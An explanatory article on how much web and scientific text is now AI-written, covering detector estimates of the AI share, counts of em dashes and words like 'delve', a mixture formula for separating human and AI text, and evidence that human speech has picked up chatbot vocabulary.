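Visokay and colleagues estimate from labelled texts that Open Pangram detects 72.5 per cent of fully AI-generated English text at their settings. Correcting Pew's 10 per cent for that detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives 0.09 / 0.715, or 12.6 per cent. The corrected figure would be 32.8 per cent if the detector caught only 28 per cent of AI pages.

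Pew's settings may well catch fewer than 72.5 per cent, since they produced fewer false alarms, but the two teams also prepared their pages differently. Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which include menus, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and left out pages where it was shorter than 500 characters. Nobody has measured how much of the gap each difference explains.

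To estimate false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran the detector on 30 crawls from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text on the web. It flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. An uncorrected count would therefore have wrongly shown a lot of AI text on bilingual sites as early as 2019. As a check, they ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of these old pages, and it flagged two.

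The number of AI-written pages that the detector misses is harder to estimate, because nobody has a large sample of today's web labeled by whether a person or AI wrote each page. Visokay and colleagues instead used known AI text, some of it from 2023 models. If text from recent models is harder to detect, the true share of AI text is higher than their estimate. They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on the English pages, but in their fitted model it was barely better than chance on web text, so the results depend mainly on Open Pangram.

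### Dashes and AI-typical words

Bestvater and colleagues also counted features that chatbots overuse, probably in part because preference training rewards them. They used only pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words, averaged over each half-year. The AI-typical words are 27 words and phrases, from "delve" and "tapestry" to ordinary ones such as "key" and "significant".

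| Half-year | Em dashes | AI-typical words | "Not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.79 | 11.94 | 0.87 |
| Late 2023 | 4.20 | 21.42 | 1.88 |
| Early 2024 | 5.32 | 25.66 | 1.90 |
| Late 2024 | 4.58 | 23.56 | 2.08 |
| Early 2025 | 6.30 | 24.79 | 2.52 |
| Late 2025 | 8.58 | 28.15 | 2.72 |
| Early 2026 | 11.19 | 26.02 | 2.36 |

The first row is the weakest evidence because a crawl from early 2023 could include only pages published in the few months after ChatGPT's release, and only the minority of those that had dates. The apparent doubling of AI-typical words within six months may be partly due to which pages happened to be included.

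From early 2024 to early 2026 the AI-typical words barely increased, although the share of .com pages flagged as AI rose from 3.76 to 9.35 per cent. One likely reason is that some of the words became more common while others became less common. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found this pattern in journals rather than on the web, using abstracts from the publisher MDPI. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of abstracts containing "crucial" fell from 9.9 to 7.9 per cent, while the share containing "enhance" rose from 8.9 to 11.6 per cent. Both words are on Pew's list.

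Offsetting changes could occur because newer models use the best-known words less or because writers remove those words. A change in the kinds of pages that carry dates could also hold the total down.

Em dashes, by contrast, showed no clear rise until 2025, when they increased rapidly. By then they were perhaps the best-known sign of chatbot writing, so if writers were deleting them, they were not deleting enough to stop the increase. Changes in which models people use may be a better explanation. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays and counted 4.1 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4o, 10.6 from the later GPT-4.1 and 1.4 from GPT-5.4. The test was small, with about ten essays per model, but if the results are roughly right, em dash use on the web could rise or fall whenever people switch models, even if they edit the text as much as before.

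### What a mixture of human and AI text implies

Suppose that AI writes a share a of all words, and that people and AI use a feature at rates h and m. The overall rate is then

f = (1 − a) × h + a × m.

If people still use 5.79 em dashes per 10,000 words, and AI writes 35 per cent of the text, the early 2026 figure of 11.19 implies

m = (11.19 − 0.65 × 5.79) / 0.35,

or about 21 em dashes per 10,000 words of AI text. The same calculation gives 52 for the AI-typical words and 5 for "not just X, it's Y".

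The 35 per cent is a share of pages, but the formula uses a share of words. If AI pages are twice as long as human ones, they hold 52 per cent of the words, and the implied AI rate drops to 16 dashes per 10,000 words. If they are half as long, they hold 21 per cent and the rate is 31. Many flagged pages also contain human sentences. And if people have started to use more dashes, say 8 per 10,000 words, the implied AI rate at a 35 per cent share is 17.

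Freeburg's essays allow a rough check on the implied rate of 21 em dashes per 10,000 words. The median of the twelve models was 41, about twice as many. The web figures fit equally well whether writers delete half of a chatbot's dashes before publishing, or delete none and AI writes only 15 per cent of the words. Chatbots may also use fewer dashes in product descriptions than in essays. People seem to, since Freeburg's sample of eight published human essays averaged 32 per 10,000 words, more than five times Pew's figure for early 2023.

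The mixture formula cannot measure selection on its own. It is one equation with at least three unknowns, and the rate in published AI text already reflects what writers chose or changed.

### Similar and cheerful pages

Dolezal and colleagues compared 33 monthly samples of new websites, from August 2022 to May 2025. Pages flagged as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were, though the absolute difference was small (embedding similarities of 0.070 and 0.053). The difference in sentiment was larger. Flagged pages had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, which was 107 per cent higher than the 0.34 for other pages.

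These percentages compare two groups of pages, so they do not mean that the web became 107 per cent more positive. If the scores within each group stay the same and the AI share rises from zero to 35 per cent, the average positivity score across all pages rises from 0.34 to 0.47. This could happen without platforms selecting anything or AI making any page more positive, if companies mainly use AI for advertising that was always upbeat.

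The researchers correlated each month's AI share with the similarity and positive sentiment of that month's texts. The correlations were 0.47 for similarity and 0.56 for positive sentiment, both statistically significant. But the AI share rose through nearly the whole period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025. A stronger test would remove the long-term trend and check whether the text became more positive in the months when the AI share jumped.

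They found no significant correlation with factual errors (−0.19) or uniform style (0.24), though most Americans they surveyed believed that AI had increased both. Neither result is strong evidence against a correlation. With 33 data points, a measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.5. The measure of style was the overlap in three-character sequences, which may miss much of what readers notice. For factual errors, 50 people checked claims from five articles each, which is at most about eight articles per month. With so few articles, the monthly error rate is mostly noise, which makes a real correlation harder to detect.

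### Excess words in scientific papers

Journals offer a longer and better-dated record. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) use 379 style words that Kobak and colleagues (2025) found had become markedly more common in biomedical abstracts by 2024. They fit a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extend it to predict how often the word would have appeared without chatbots.

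In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, compared with the 33 per cent predicted by the trend line. The simplest estimate treats the excess as the share of AI-assisted abstracts. This gives a minimum of 17 per cent, because some abstracts written with AI help would have contained "these" anyway. Kobak and colleagues used such gaps to estimate a minimum of 14 per cent for 2024.

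The mixture formula gives a better bound. If q is the observed share of abstracts with the word and p is the predicted human share, the AI share is (q − p) / (m − p), where m is the unknown share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word. Since m cannot exceed 1, the AI share is at least (q − p) / (1 − p) = 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues count abstracts that contain any of a large group of such words, which brings m close to 1 and the bound close to the true share.

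By this method, 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers showed signs of AI assistance, however little, in December 2025. In passages of equal length, the figure was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections.

The estimate is sensitive to the predicted share of human-written papers containing marker words, because these words were already common. One group of them appeared in 83 per cent of full papers in 2022 and 95 per cent in 2025. If the human share stayed at 83 per cent, the formula gives an AI share of 0.12 / 0.17, or 71 per cent. If people writing without AI had picked up the words, raising the human share to 88 per cent, the formula gives 58 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes in human vocabulary to be small and slow compared with the effect of direct AI editing. Their high estimates broadly agree with surveys of researchers.

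Journal selection could also affect the numbers. In 2025 the estimated share of papers written with AI help was 37 per cent for countries where most people speak English natively and 72 per cent elsewhere. If editors used to reject papers for clumsy English, they may now accept more papers that AI has polished. For example, if half of all submissions had AI help and were accepted 1.5 times as often as the rest, 60 per cent of published papers would have had AI help.

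In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the use of 14,484 words changed trend after 2022 in 2.5 million full papers from five fields. They found that 796 words surged in use, 199 declined (including "good" and "happen"), and 71 rose and then fell. Computer science changed most and mathematics hardly at all. The variety of words within papers showed no significant change of trend in any field.

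Standard statements about licences, data and authors' roles can make papers look more alike in topic than they are. Biomedical papers seemed to grow more similar, and faster after 2022, as one would expect if chatbots were narrowing research, but most of the decline in diversity disappeared after researchers filtered out 105 such phrases. Dolezal and colleagues removed menus and footers from web pages and analysed only the longest paragraph of each, which should reduce this problem, but pages can also resemble one another because they sell the same things.

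### The fall of "delve"

In March and April 2024, several papers pointed out that scientists had suddenly begun to write "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million preprints and found that these words began to appear less often in April 2024. "Significant", which chatbots also favour, kept becoming more common. They argue that scientists were avoiding words that would reveal their use of chatbots, but overlooked words too ordinary to arouse suspicion.

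Other researchers had attributed the decline of "delve" to a new model, GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a decline caused by GPT-4o would have started later. Their timing argument is good, but it covers only the start of the decline and doesn't explain why "delve" stayed rare. Companies can also adjust a chatbot between major releases. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) later compared human texts with versions edited by several GPT models. GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models, which supports a role for the models too.

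Authors who want to avoid a word can delete it, tell the chatbot not to use it, or reject the draft and ask for another. Geng and Trotta tried the second option, telling GPT-4o-mini to avoid four notorious words when revising abstracts. The words became less frequent but still appeared.

Less well-known features of scientific prose kept changing after 2024. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) analysed about 639,000 preprint abstracts, up to April 2026. "Delve" and "insight" became more common and then declined, so a researcher who tracked only "delve" would have concluded that AI's influence on scientific writing was fading. But the use of "across" continued to rise, words grew longer, and the trend in em dashes shifted upwards in artificial intelligence, statistics, biology and medicine.

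### Evidence from speech

People who read a lot of chatbot text may start to write like a chatbot without using one. This is hard to detect in published writing, because a word in a paper may come from the author or from the software. Yakura and colleagues therefore studied podcasts, using a classifier to keep only episodes that sounded unscripted. They predicted how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words whose earlier trends had matched it. In science and technology podcasts, speakers said "delve" 44 per cent more often than predicted 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but later said it 15 per cent less often than predicted.

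An experiment with 496 people shows how this could happen. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures, using the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. The synonym each person saw was chosen at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

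Imitation nevertheless seems too weak to explain the largest changes in writing. In MDPI abstracts, "underscore" was about 31 times as common in 2025 as in 2021. Of the twelve words whose use changed most clearly in the podcasts, it was the only one that declined. Authors may imitate other papers more readily than they change how they speak, but such a large rise in writing during a decline in speech suggests that the increase came from software.

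The way the words cluster also suggests that chatbots revised some of the papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that 59.3 per cent of the biomedical papers that used "delve" in 2024 also used "underscore", and that such pairs had become much more common since 2022. A chatbot that revises a whole paper would add several of the words it overuses. But part of the increase would happen anyway, because any two words appear together more often once both are more common.

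### How much selection can explain

Selection by journals is a poor explanation for the rise of these words. If abstracts with "underscore" became 31 times as common only because journals preferred them, that preference would have to be as strong as the one psychology journals show for significant results, and no editor is known to prefer a verb that strongly. AI drafting and editing, along with some imitation, explain the rise far better. Selection may still have contributed earlier, when people's choices among outputs were used to train the chatbots.

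The frequency of "delve" in MDPI abstracts fell from about 0.3 per cent in 2024 to 0.1 per cent in 2025, a drop of roughly two thirds, although the rounding leaves a wide margin. Authors could have caused this by choosing between drafts, but they would have had to select strongly against the word. If the drafts stayed the same and each author chose between two, a draft containing "delve" would nearly always compete with one that doesn't, because the word is rare. Authors would then have to reject the draft with "delve" five times out of six to cut its frequency by two thirds. Editing is the more likely method, because deleting the word takes a second and keeps the rest of the draft.

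An author who deletes "delve" from a chatbot's draft keeps its argument, structure and other vocabulary, whereas rejecting the whole draft removes the word and everything that tends to accompany it. If most authors edit rather than reject, a falling count of notorious words is a poor measure of how much AI text enters the training data for later models.

Editing or rejecting drafts cannot explain the fall in speech, because people in unscripted conversation have no draft. Some people must have stopped saying the word, either to avoid sounding like a chatbot or because they came across it less often. Human vocabulary therefore shifted in both directions within two years, which weakens every estimate that assumes it stayed constant.

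The available figures for em dashes on the web are not enough to estimate the effect of selection. The rise could reflect a change of models, a growing amount of AI text, or writers who once removed dashes and no longer do. Platform bans and deletions add further uncertainty.

To separate these causes, researchers would need three kinds of records from the same period. The first is every draft that a group of consenting writers received from a chatbot, paired with the version they published. The second is each popular model's output on a fixed set of prompts, collected monthly, which would show when a company had changed the model. The third is new writing by people who verifiably used no AI.

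Researchers who had a group's drafts could easily calculate how much of a change came from choosing among drafts and how much from editing. If the drafts averaged 40 em dashes per 10,000 words, the chosen drafts 36, and the published texts 21, then choosing would account for 4 of the 19 lost dashes and editing for 15. For journals and platforms, researchers would need the same counts for the texts that editors and moderators rejected.
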